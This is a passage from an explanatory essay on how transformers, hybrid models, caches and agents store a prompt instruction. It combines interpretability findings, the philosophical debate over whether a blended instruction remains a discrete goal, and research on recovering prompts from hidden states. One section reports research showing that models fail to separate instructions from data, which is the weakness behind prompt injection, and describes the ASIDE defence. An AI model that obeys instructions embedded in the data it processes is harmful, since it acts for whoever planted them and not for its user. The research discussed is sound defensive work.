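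They also compared published Pythia transformers and Mamba models of similar size, all trained on the same text. The prompt was a made-up phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", followed by a request for one person's number. With about 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The largest Mamba model also never succeeded in copying 300 tokens of shuffled text. Its state had enough bits to store texts like these, so the counting limit can't explain the failures.

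One of their tests is more encouraging for instructions. The model had to find a short sequence of letters in a longer string and write down the letters that followed it. Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training when it was given the sequence after the string, but it scored perfectly on them when it was given the sequence first. It then only had to remember what to look for and could ignore the rest.

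An instruction at the start of a prompt is similar, because it is short and the model can use it when processing the rest. A fixed-state model might therefore keep "Answer in French" while losing most of a document that follows.

### What hybrid models changed

These comparisons are now out of date because many newer models combine the two designs. In these hybrid models, most layers keep a fixed-size state, and a few use ordinary attention with a growing cache. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released hybrids. It also cites a 2024 study by Waleffe and colleagues, in which a small share of attention layers closed much of the gap on recall.

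*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that recall improved as the share of full-attention layers grew, especially with fewer than three fixed-state layers for each full-attention layer. General text prediction hardly changed. The paper recommends three to six fixed-state layers for each full-attention layer.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers in three hybrid models, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models then failed every retrieval test, and better prompts didn't help. Keeping 15 percent of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

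That seems too strong in light of *The Key Handoff*. In the hybrids it examines, two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. The experiment replaced those layers' memory with one that held a different fact, and left the query unchanged. It also removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. In four hybrids, the recurrent layers could still retrieve the fact from their own memory. Normally, though, the last attention layer has already made the right answer much more likely than the alternatives, so the recurrent memory can change the probabilities without determining the answer.

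The two findings may be compatible. Michalak and Abreu tested older models and removed all the attention, and the recurrent layers may need earlier attention layers to form a usable query.

The hybrid models trained for *Physics of Language Models* (2026) still couldn't reliably combine two facts from the input. The paper also points out that accuracy alone can't show whether a fixed-state layer fails to store a fact or fails to read it back.

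In a hybrid model, the attention layers keep separate entries for "Answer in French.", and any later query in those layers can reach them. The other layers store the instruction only as part of a sum, so how much of it a query can recover depends on everything else in that sum.

### Sliding windows and trained caches

Gemma 3 4B uses attention in every layer, but it ends up in a similar position when a long conversation pushes the instruction outside the window of its 29 sliding-window layers. The output would be the same whether the program deleted the instruction's entries from those layers' caches or masked them, leaving them stored but unreachable.

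*Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a repeating pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer, which makes layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 global. The last four layers therefore can't attend to a distant instruction. They depend on what earlier layers have brought into the residual streams of nearby positions. Information can also travel beyond the window in steps. A position 1,000 tokens after the instruction can attend to it in layer 1, and a position another 1,000 tokens on can attend to the result in layer 2, but the later position then receives only what the middle one computed from the instruction.

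The Gemma Team found that the ratio of local to global layers had little effect on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. This is weak evidence that distant instructions are not lost, because recall can change while prediction stays steady, as it did in the hybrid tests. The Mamba models that failed the phone book test also had slightly better perplexity than the transformers that beat them on it.

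Some programs save space by moving cache entries out of the graphics processor's memory. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, treats this as an intermediate state, because attention can't use the moved entries for the moment but the program can bring them back without processing the text again. The survey classifies deletion from the cache as an irrecoverable loss of information. That is true only if the text is gone too, because otherwise the program can rebuild the entries from the text, as Qasim and colleagues did.

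A trained cache is the closest modern equivalent of the juicer. Eyuboglu and colleagues replace the cache entries of a long document with a much smaller set of keys and values, which they call a Cartridge. They train only these vectors and leave the model's weights unchanged. When they trained the vectors just to predict the document's text, the model could recite the document perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it did badly on other kinds of question even though the Cartridge held the whole text.

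They solved this by having the model generate conversations about the document, then training the cache until the model's predictions matched those it made with the full text in its context. On average across their benchmarks, the trained cache gave answers as good as those from the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. The method also worked for a 484,000-token textbook, far more than the model could normally take in.

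If such a document contained the sentence "Answer in French," that sentence's own entries would be erased, and no entry in the finished cache would belong to it. The program could also delete the document. The sentence might still affect the answers through the trained vectors.

### Agents that delete or summarise their context

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a search engine. Each search result goes into the context, which soon becomes very long. Some agents therefore have a model summarise the history, then continue from the summary. Gou warns that the summary can lose details and conditions. "Answer in French unless the customer writes in Spanish" might become "The customer wants French". The summary would replace the original instruction, and the model would follow the shorter version with no sign that anything was missing.

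Other agents delete old material outright. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (June 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied a simple version. Their program keeps the five most recent rounds of tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. It leaves the model's reasoning, tool calls and any error messages in place. The pages remain in a separate store, where the agent can reopen them.

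They tested models from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in six of their comparisons. In the first five, the agents searched a fixed collection of documents with either BM25, an old keyword-based method, or AgentIR, a newer one designed for agents. The last uses GAIA, a set of questions that the agents researched on the live web.

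| Search | Model | Without masking | With masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 |
| AgentIR | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5 | 84.3 | +3.8 |
| AgentIR | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 |
| AgentIR | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 |
| Live web (GAIA) | GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8 | 68.0 | −4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by how well the agent performs without masking. When the search method is poor, the context contains little useful evidence, so masking has limited benefit. A mid-performing model with good search gains the most, because it has the evidence but struggles to pick it out. The best models can already ignore irrelevant material, and masking sometimes removes something they would have used.

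DeepSeek's gain of 3.8 points doesn't fit this neatly. The largest loss, 4.8 points on GAIA, may not mean much, because the percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, where that loss would be a difference of five answers. Masking also led to more searching. The agent with the largest gain made about 53 extra tool calls per question, so some of its improvement may come from the additional work.

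To learn why masking often does no harm, they measured attention at the start of each new reasoning step, averaged over layers and three models. The models' own earlier reasoning received 53.7 percent of the attention, and all tool results together received 25.6 percent. The latest tool results received about 10 percent, those from the round before 1.7 percent, and older ones about 0.7 percent per round. Agents also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a search.

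By these measures, the old results were still available but received little attention. Some were needed anyway. For GPT-OSS-120B with AgentIR, masking made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, so the score barely changed. An average over all layers can easily hide a single head that looks up one important fact on an old page.

The program masked only tool results. The user's question and the system prompt stayed in the context, so the agents could always attend to their goal.

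## The argument that a stated goal is blended away

Someone can accept that the entries for "Answer in French." stay in the cache and still deny that they include a goal. On this view, a neural network turns an instruction into patterns of numbers that also carry everything else it has read, so there is nothing left to point to. The argument has four steps:

1. Processing turns the instruction into activity spread over many numbers.
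2. The same activity also carries everything else in the context.
3. Something mixed in this way has no part that is the goal.
4. So after processing, there is no discrete goal to find.

The juicer picture expresses the same idea. An apple and a carrot go in, and no part of the juice is the apple.

The conclusion follows only if the mixture is all that remains. That was true of the translation network that kept only one vector for an English sentence, but it is not obviously true of a transformer, which keeps its stored entries after mixing them. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because information can survive in a mixture that has no separate parts, just as a chemist can often tell that a juice contains apple.

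### Sixteen beliefs in 73 numbers

The argument goes back to a debate about human beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want assumes what they called propositional modularity, which has three parts.

Beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs and desires are also semantically interpretable, meaning that each is about something and has its effects because of what it is about. Finally, they play a causal role. Suppose Alice goes to the office wanting both to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to take her there. In everyday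 psychology, we assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there, or whether both did.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), and argued that it breaks these assumptions. The network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, with 68 connection weights and 5 biases, which are constants added to a unit's total. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and the code for "Dogs have paws" switches on six of the same eight, so the two statements depend largely on the same weights. After training, the network gave an output above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set.

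No weight in this network is dedicated to "Dogs have fur". When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed throughout, and no single difference corresponded to the new belief. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular statement played a part in a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

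*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind. In a later reply to Clark, Stich restated it, again restricting it to certain sorts of network.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument concerned knowledge that training had put into the weights. Typing "Answer in French." into Gemma changes its activity but not its weights. Ramsey and colleagues also considered activity. Critics had suggested that their network's discrete code for "Dogs have fur" was the pattern over its four hidden units, (21, 75, 73, 12). They replied that such a pattern exists only while the network has that statement as input, and that the network can have only one pattern at a time. People, by contrast, hold many beliefs for years, even while asleep.

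This was a good reply for a 1990 network, but it doesn't apply to a transformer with a cache. The keys and values are activity too, and the program keeps them for thousands of positions at once. An instruction only has to last for a conversation, so it doesn't matter that the keys and values don't last for years.

### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, and they disagree about whether language models have any. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a range of positions. Sceptics say that attributing attitudes to these models is a category error that comes from treating them as human. Milder sceptics accept such talk as a useful fiction.

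Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite side, arguing that people are good at recognising when someone answers a question and that they recognise it in chatbots too. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so a reason to think that a chatbot answers is also a reason to think that it has them. The blending argument doesn't undermine this view, because the view doesn't depend on finding a discrete state inside the model.

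This argument matters more to philosophers who look for beliefs and desires inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world in their activations, the temporary states computed for a particular text, rather than in their weights. They leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. Chalmers (2025) suggests looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs and desires without sharing all their human features.

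The search has had setbacks. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, in this case to detect whether a statement is true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. For example, a probe can't show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it as a basis for action. To tell these apart in a person, we vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine the internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

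Friedman and Duede also discuss work by Williams, who asks whether the internal vectors that make a model carry out a task could count as intentions. Williams finds that they have some features of intentions, such as abstract content, but not all.

Somebody stated the goal "Answer in French." in words, so we can ask the narrower question of where the model holds that information without settling whether the model wants anything.

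### Two kinds of blending

"Blending" can mean that attention adds up values from different positions, or that a single vector carries several pieces of information. These have different consequences for an instruction.

Suppose a prompt contains the instructions "Answer in French." and "Be brief.", and that one attention head has the value (1, 0) at "French" and (0, 1) at "brief". A later query gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Ignoring the small weights on other tokens, the head's output is

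$$0.6\,(1,0)+0.4\,(0,1)=(0.6,\,0.4).$$

The blending argument is right that nobody could work out the two values from this result alone. A single token with the value (0.6, 0.4) and all the weight would give the same output, and so would equal weights on (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3).

But both original values are still in the cache. The next query might weight them 0.1 and 0.9, which gives (0.1, 0.9). Anyone who knows the weights can recover the original values from the two outputs. Nine tenths of the first output minus four tenths of the second is (0.5, 0), and dividing by 0.5 gives (1, 0), the value at "French".

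The head's output then goes into the residual stream at the reading position, which already carries other information. The second kind of blending, superposition, occurs there. A vector with $n$ components could give each of $n$ features its own component, but networks can represent more features than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features, and credits *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, with showing that it occurs in small networks.

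Suppose a two-dimensional vector stores three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for "French", (−0.5, 0.87) for "brief" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "polite". The vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and count the feature as present if the result is positive.

| Features present | Vector | Reading for "French" | Reading for "brief" | Reading for "polite" |
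|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French, brief | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French, brief, polite | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one or two features are present, every reading is correct, even though neither of the vector's two components belongs to any single feature. But all three features together cancel, leaving the same vector as if none were present. Superposition therefore preserves information only when few features are present at once.

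According to the blending argument, such a mixture has no part that is the goal. That is correct if a part has to be a component of the vector, but a direction can also be singled out and removed. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model then got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Information can therefore have its own effects even when it shares a vector with other information, and researchers can test for those effects.

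### Carrying out several tasks at once

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that models can carry out several tasks in one step. If blending destroyed a task, a model given two together should do neither. The tasks were stated through examples, not instructions. One prompt mixed twenty examples each of four kinds of addition, with the answer written in digits, English, French or Spanish, and ended with a new problem, such as "91 + 83".

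A model that followed all four tasks equally would give each correct answer a probability of 0.25. For one such prompt, the probabilities were about 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, so the four correct answers received nearly all of the probability. Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 had different preferences. In each of the four sets of tasks, every model gave a noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks.

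Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition and distinguish it from the superposition of features in a vector, because it shows up in the model's output. Task superposition doesn't require training on mixed prompts. They trained a small model from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second or the sixth letter of a string. When they gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples of those two tasks, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

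Xiong and colleagues also looked at task vectors, which make a model perform a task when inserted into a prompt that doesn't state it. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B made it assign probability to both tasks' answers. But it also assigned more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed the mixing ratio less closely. They therefore say that averaging the vectors can produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

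The effect rarely lasts beyond the first token, because once the program has picked a token that fits one task, the model tends to continue with that task alone. This makes the result less striking than it may seem, since a model that is unsure which task the prompt calls for would also divide its probability among the possible answers. The formula that Xiong and colleagues offer as a rough guide describes this uncertainty by adding up the answers for each task, weighted by the probability that the prompt specifies that task. Instructions such as "Answer in French." and "Be brief." differ from these tasks because a single answer can satisfy both. The finding still shows that several tasks can remain distinguishable after the model has combined them.

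In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the combination into each example's contribution, though only for prompts with one task. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, giving it three, five or ten examples of a task followed by a new input. At the last token, they added up the outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for the task, which gave one vector for the prompt. To get a single example's contribution, they let the last token attend only to that example and the new input. They then fitted a weighted sum of these single-example vectors to the vector from the full prompt.

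The fitted vectors closely matched the actual ones. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5 percent of the variance. Inserting the fitted vector into prompts without examples restored most of the effect of the real one. This would help explain what Xiong and colleagues saw, since examples of different tasks would each add their own contribution.

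The weights in the sum depend partly on which examples are clear. If the task is to write a word in capitals, an example whose input is already in capitals is ambiguous, because it fits simple copying just as well. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the heads gave the clear ones more attention. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear examples in other prompts, the preference disappeared. The blend at the last token therefore depends on separate entries at the examples' own positions, and researchers can change those entries one example at a time.

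### The reply from the cache

In Gemma 3 4B, the cache holds 278,528 numbers for the four tokens of "Answer in French.", and no other token shares them. The blending argument starts from the premise that processing turns the instruction into distributed activity. Processing does produce distributed activity, including mixtures at later positions, but it leaves the instruction's own entries in place. A later query may read a mixture in which no part is the goal, but the cache still has a part that belongs to the instruction.

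This is a discrete form of storage by the standards of 1990. Critics had told Ramsey and colleagues that a word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still store it discretely, because someone who knows the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that a hidden code of this kind in their network would seriously threaten their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one. The code in a transformer's cache isn't hidden, because the program indexes every entry by its position. Deleting an instruction's entries may not remove all its information from the cache, though, because the entries at later positions may have taken some of it up.

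The question about Alice also has a clear meaning here. Take the prompt "Answer in French. The customer reads only French." Either sentence could be enough to produce a French answer. A researcher can block attention to the first sentence, then to the second, then to both, and compare the answers. The comparison may show that only one sentence mattered, that both did, or that either was enough. A researcher can't do this with the small network from 1990, because it has no set of weights that belongs to one statement.

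### Entries that already contain earlier text

A defender of the blending argument can reply that the cached entries are no less blended than the mixtures that later queries read, because from layer 2 onwards each entry reflects the tokens before it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, examples took in information from earlier ones, and blocking that flow changed how much attention each example received.

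The objection is right about what an entry contains, but the causal mask keeps later text out, so the entries of an instruction that opens the prompt reflect only the instruction itself. If the instruction comes at the end of a long document, its entries may reflect anything in the document.

The entries are therefore separated by position but not by content. This shows that the model doesn't compress the whole context into one vector, but not that each entry holds a single piece of information.

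### Separate tokens are not separate goals

The cache has an entry for each token, and none of the four tokens in "Answer in French." is the goal. "Don't answer in French." contains the same words but is the opposite instruction. Given "Answer questions about Peru in French and questions about Chad in Spanish", a model that no longer represented which language goes with which country would still have an entry for each country and each language. The semantic networks that Ramsey and colleagues used as a contrast had a separate node for every proposition, whereas the cache has no separate entry for a proposition.

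A model has to link the words that belong together, and there is some evidence about how it does this. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that language models add a shared vector to things that belong together. In the example, "Peru" and "French" would share one vector, and "Chad" and "Spanish" another. These vectors would be cached with everything else at those positions. But a vector shows what belongs together only when it is compared with the others, so the entry for "French" doesn't contain what makes French the language for Peru.

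Some goals are never stated. A user who writes "My grandmother will read this, and she only knows French" gives the model a good reason to answer in French without telling it to. The model has to infer the goal, and it can't store the result at a position before the relevant words have appeared.

This objection weakens the reply more than the one about mixed entries does. The cache keeps the statement of a goal separate. To locate the goal itself, we need to know where the model combines the words into something it can act on, which may be at the last word of the instruction, at the full stop or well after it.

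### Instructions that the model should only read

Prompts also contain instructions that the user doesn't want the model to follow. A user might ask the model to summarize an e-mail that contains the words "Answer in French", or to translate a sign. Those words get cache entries too. If quoted and obeyed instructions are stored the same way, finding an instruction in the cache can't show that the model has it as a goal.

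Whether an instruction and a quotation of the same words are stored in the same way depends on the order of the text. The prompts "Answer in French. What is the capital of Peru?" and "Answer in French. That is what the sign on the door says." begin with the same four tokens, so the causal mask makes the entries for those tokens identical in every layer. Those entries therefore can't indicate whether the model should obey. If the model treats the two prompts differently, the difference must come from later positions.

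If the mention of the sign comes first, as in "The sign on the door says: Answer in French", the cache entries for the instruction can reflect that it is a quotation. Chat programs likewise put a marker before each part of a conversation to show whether the text comes from the company, the user or a tool. A model could use these markers to store a web page's instructions differently from the user's, but it has to learn to do so in training.

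Models haven't reliably learned to separate instructions from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted a short extra request, whose answer was easy to spot, either among the instructions or in the text the model was supposed to work on. A model that keeps the two apart should carry out the request only when it is among the instructions. None of the models they tested did this consistently. Changes to the prompt and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

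Zverev and colleagues later proposed ASIDE (2025), which builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model. The program marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees before layer 1. The word "French" in a document then starts with a different vector from "French" in an instruction, so even the layer 1 cache entries differ. The researchers report that models trained this way separated instructions from data much better without losing general ability.

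In an ordinary model, then, an entry can hold the content of an instruction without its status as an instruction. Millière and Buckner similarly distinguish, for representations in general, between the information an internal state carries and the information the model uses. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a given piece of information. A probe that finds "French" at the instruction's positions would also find it at the positions of the sign on the door.

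### Goals learned in training

A chatbot also has aims that nobody states in the prompt, such as being polite or refusing to help with a crime. It acquired these aims in training, so they are in the weights and have no entries in the cache. The 1990 argument applies to them much as Ramsey and colleagues wrote it, since they were discussing what training puts into weights.

In small models, training can store several things in the same weights. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking (2026)* examined networks trained on several arithmetic tasks at once and found that the solutions overlapped in the weights without destroying one another. Those networks are far simpler than a chatbot, and arithmetic tasks aren't goals in any rich sense, but the results give no sign that training gives each task its own weights.

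Whether a model acts on a stated goal also depends on its weights. Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only to predict text can't reliably follow instructions. Given "Answer in French.", such a model might continue with more instructions, as if it were completing an exam paper. The cache has entries for all four tokens, but the model lacks the further training that makes a chatbot treat them as an instruction. When a user asks a chatbot for something it has learned to refuse, the request is also in the cache, but the chatbot doesn't carry it out.

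The origin of a goal also matters in philosophy. Butlin (2025), whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, distinguishes agents from systems that have desires. An agent only has to learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal. A desire has to belong to a coherent set of goals that the system has learned. Most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers, so they have no desires in this sense. On this view, "Answer in French." wouldn't be a desire of the model's even if researchers found it stored separately in the cache.

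The reply from the cache therefore covers only goals stated in the prompt. A company can remove "Answer in French." by deleting a line from its system prompt and recomputing the cache. To remove a goal that came from training, the company has to change the weights, which the model's other abilities also depend on.

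## Whether the exact prompt can be recovered from internal states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in exact arithmetic, two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector at the last position. That vector therefore determines the whole prompt, word for word. In the Peru prompt, it is the residual stream at position 11 after the last layer, from which the model predicts "La". The blending argument is most plausible for this vector, because attention has mixed information from all eleven positions into it 34 times. Even so, changing "Answer in French." to "Reply in French." would almost always change the vector.

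### What the theorem covers

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Two different inputs that give the same output are called a collision. The theorem concerns the function that takes a prompt to the last layer's vector at the prompt's last position. It assumes a fixed vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components. The starting weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts collide is zero.

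It follows that the vectors at all positions of a layer together determine the prompt, because two prompts with the same full set would also produce the same final vector. But even if the full set determines the prompt, the last vector alone may not, since a network could keep every token at its own position and still lose most of them at the last one. The single-position result is therefore the one that bears on blending.

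A language model's input is one of a finite number of token sequences, and random weights are very unlikely to map two of them to exactly the same point. In the earlier example, a head's output of (0.6, 0.4) could have come from many different pairs of values because the values could be any vectors.

### Why collisions have probability zero

Suppose a tiny model knows only the words "French" and "brief", with the single numbers $f$ and $b$ as their embeddings. Its final state is the last word's number plus $w$ times the number of the word before. The prompts "French brief" and "brief French" then differ by

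$$(wf+b)-(wb+f)=(w-1)(f-b).$$

They collide only if $w=1$, which makes word order irrelevant, or if $f=b$, which gives both words the same embedding. In the three-dimensional space of possible weights $(w,f,b)$, these cases form two planes. A plane has no volume, so randomly chosen weights lie on one of them with probability zero.

The real proof does the same for billions of weights. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and $r(s;\theta)$ for the final vector of prompt $s$. The function

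$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

is zero exactly when the prompts $s$ and $s'$ collide. The model is built from sums, products, exponentials and similar operations, all of which are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. This makes $h$ analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, the general term for a set with no volume. The function $\max(0,x)$, common in older networks, isn't analytic, and it is zero on half the number line. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them use analytic functions.

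We still need to show that $h$ isn't zero everywhere, which takes only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off attention and the MLPs and give those two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, we can make one head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

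The probability of a collision stays at zero after each training step. A gradient descent step is also an analytic function of the weights, and outside a set of measure zero it can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to every layer, but points out that the proof leaves out common practices such as clipping large updates and training in low precision. On a computer, the weights also come from a finite grid, so a set of measure zero could include all of them. For real models, the evidence has to come from tests.

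### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection of texts, and compared the last-position vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were closer than about $10^{-6}$, and found no collisions in any model, including several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of code, typically differing only in line breaks at the end.

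They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs of prompts, again without a collision. This is still a tiny sample, because a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens allows about $4\times10^{59}$ prompts of eleven tokens.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Even if a vector determines the prompt, someone still has to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient search from the last vector alone to future work. Their reconstruction algorithm, SIPIT, requires the vectors at every position of one layer. (Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, wrongly describes it as working from a single state.)

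Suppose someone has the model and a copy of its four vectors for "Answer in French." At position 1, the algorithm runs the model on one candidate token after another until "Answer" produces a vector that matches the copy. It then tries "Answer" followed by each candidate until it finds "in", and continues this way to the full stop. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 2 doesn't depend on "French", so the algorithm can find each token without knowing the later ones. The Peru prompt would take at most 11 × 262,000 checks, or about 2.9 million.

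SIPIT finds the right token sooner by adjusting a trial embedding so that the model's output moves closer to the copied vector, then testing the token with the nearest embedding. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour per prompt.

SIPIT's success is weak evidence against blending, because the method identifies each token from that token's own position, where the residual stream started from the token's embedding. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also recovered text from cached keys and values.

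In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant on GPT-2 Small, using ten-token prompts from web pages and the last layer's vectors at every position. Their program adjusts the trial embedding for up to a fixed number of steps without testing any tokens. Only then does it test the nearest tokens, and it accepts the first that reproduces the copied vector. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9 percent of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts. But 10,000 candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the last stage comes close to simply trying everything. They also ran SIPIT on the same 100 prompts as their own program:

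| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

Most failures involved the most common words in English. Of the 542 wrong tokens in the 450 prompts, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small error in the trial embedding leads the program to choose a neighbouring token. The program recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably. In "Answer in French.", it would be more likely to get "in" wrong than "French".

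These are failures of the search. Only the correct token reproduces the copied vector almost perfectly, so the program can detect its own mistakes without knowing the text. SIPIT's perfect score on the same prompts confirms that the vectors still contained the information.

### Precision, length and cost

The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited digits. In Gemma 3 4B, the last position's vector has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits in total, and a token takes 18 bits. By the same counting argument as for fixed-state models, one vector can distinguish prompts of at most about 2,275 arbitrary tokens. Gemma accepts prompts many times longer, so some long prompts must share a final vector, and the theorem can't hold exactly at those lengths on real hardware. Most of these prompts would be gibberish that nobody will type. The vectors at all positions together don't have this length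 limit, and neither does the cache.

Coarser rounding produces collisions that researchers can actually find. von Strauss rounded the last-position vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. At 8 bits per number there were no collisions, but at 4 bits there were 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to multiples of $\delta$ moves each number by at most $\delta/2$, and a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. If the two closest vectors are a distance $m$ apart, they can't meet as long as

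$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the step has to be smaller than $m/64$. Von Strauss used a crude method, setting the step from the largest number in each layer, and a better method might cause fewer collisions.

Rounding the weights, rather than the vectors, produces a slightly different model whose vectors still have fine resolution. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits and found no collisions.

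Adding noise doesn't easily hide the prompt either. Bell tested 1,536 kinds of random noise on vectors from a single layer, against an attacker with a list of candidate prompts. None hid the prompt moderately well while keeping the model's predictions moderately intact. So an attacker whose list includes the right prompt may need only one vector, even a noisy one, to identify it.

There is little evidence on long prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between vectors grew with prompt length at first and then levelled off. In tests of prompts up to 512 tokens long, von Strauss found that distances stayed fairly stable but the distance per differing token fell. This fall may mean little, because two random prompts differ at most positions, so dividing the same distance by the number of differing tokens gives a smaller result for longer prompts. These results don't cover the tens of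 thousands of tokens that current models read.

The search also takes longer when the model has a larger vocabulary. On ten-token prompts, SIPIT took an average of 112 seconds in Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 549 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 128,000.

Some internal states have no prompt to recover because no prompt could produce them. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely creates such a state. The concept injection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment would be an example.

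### A hash also identifies its text

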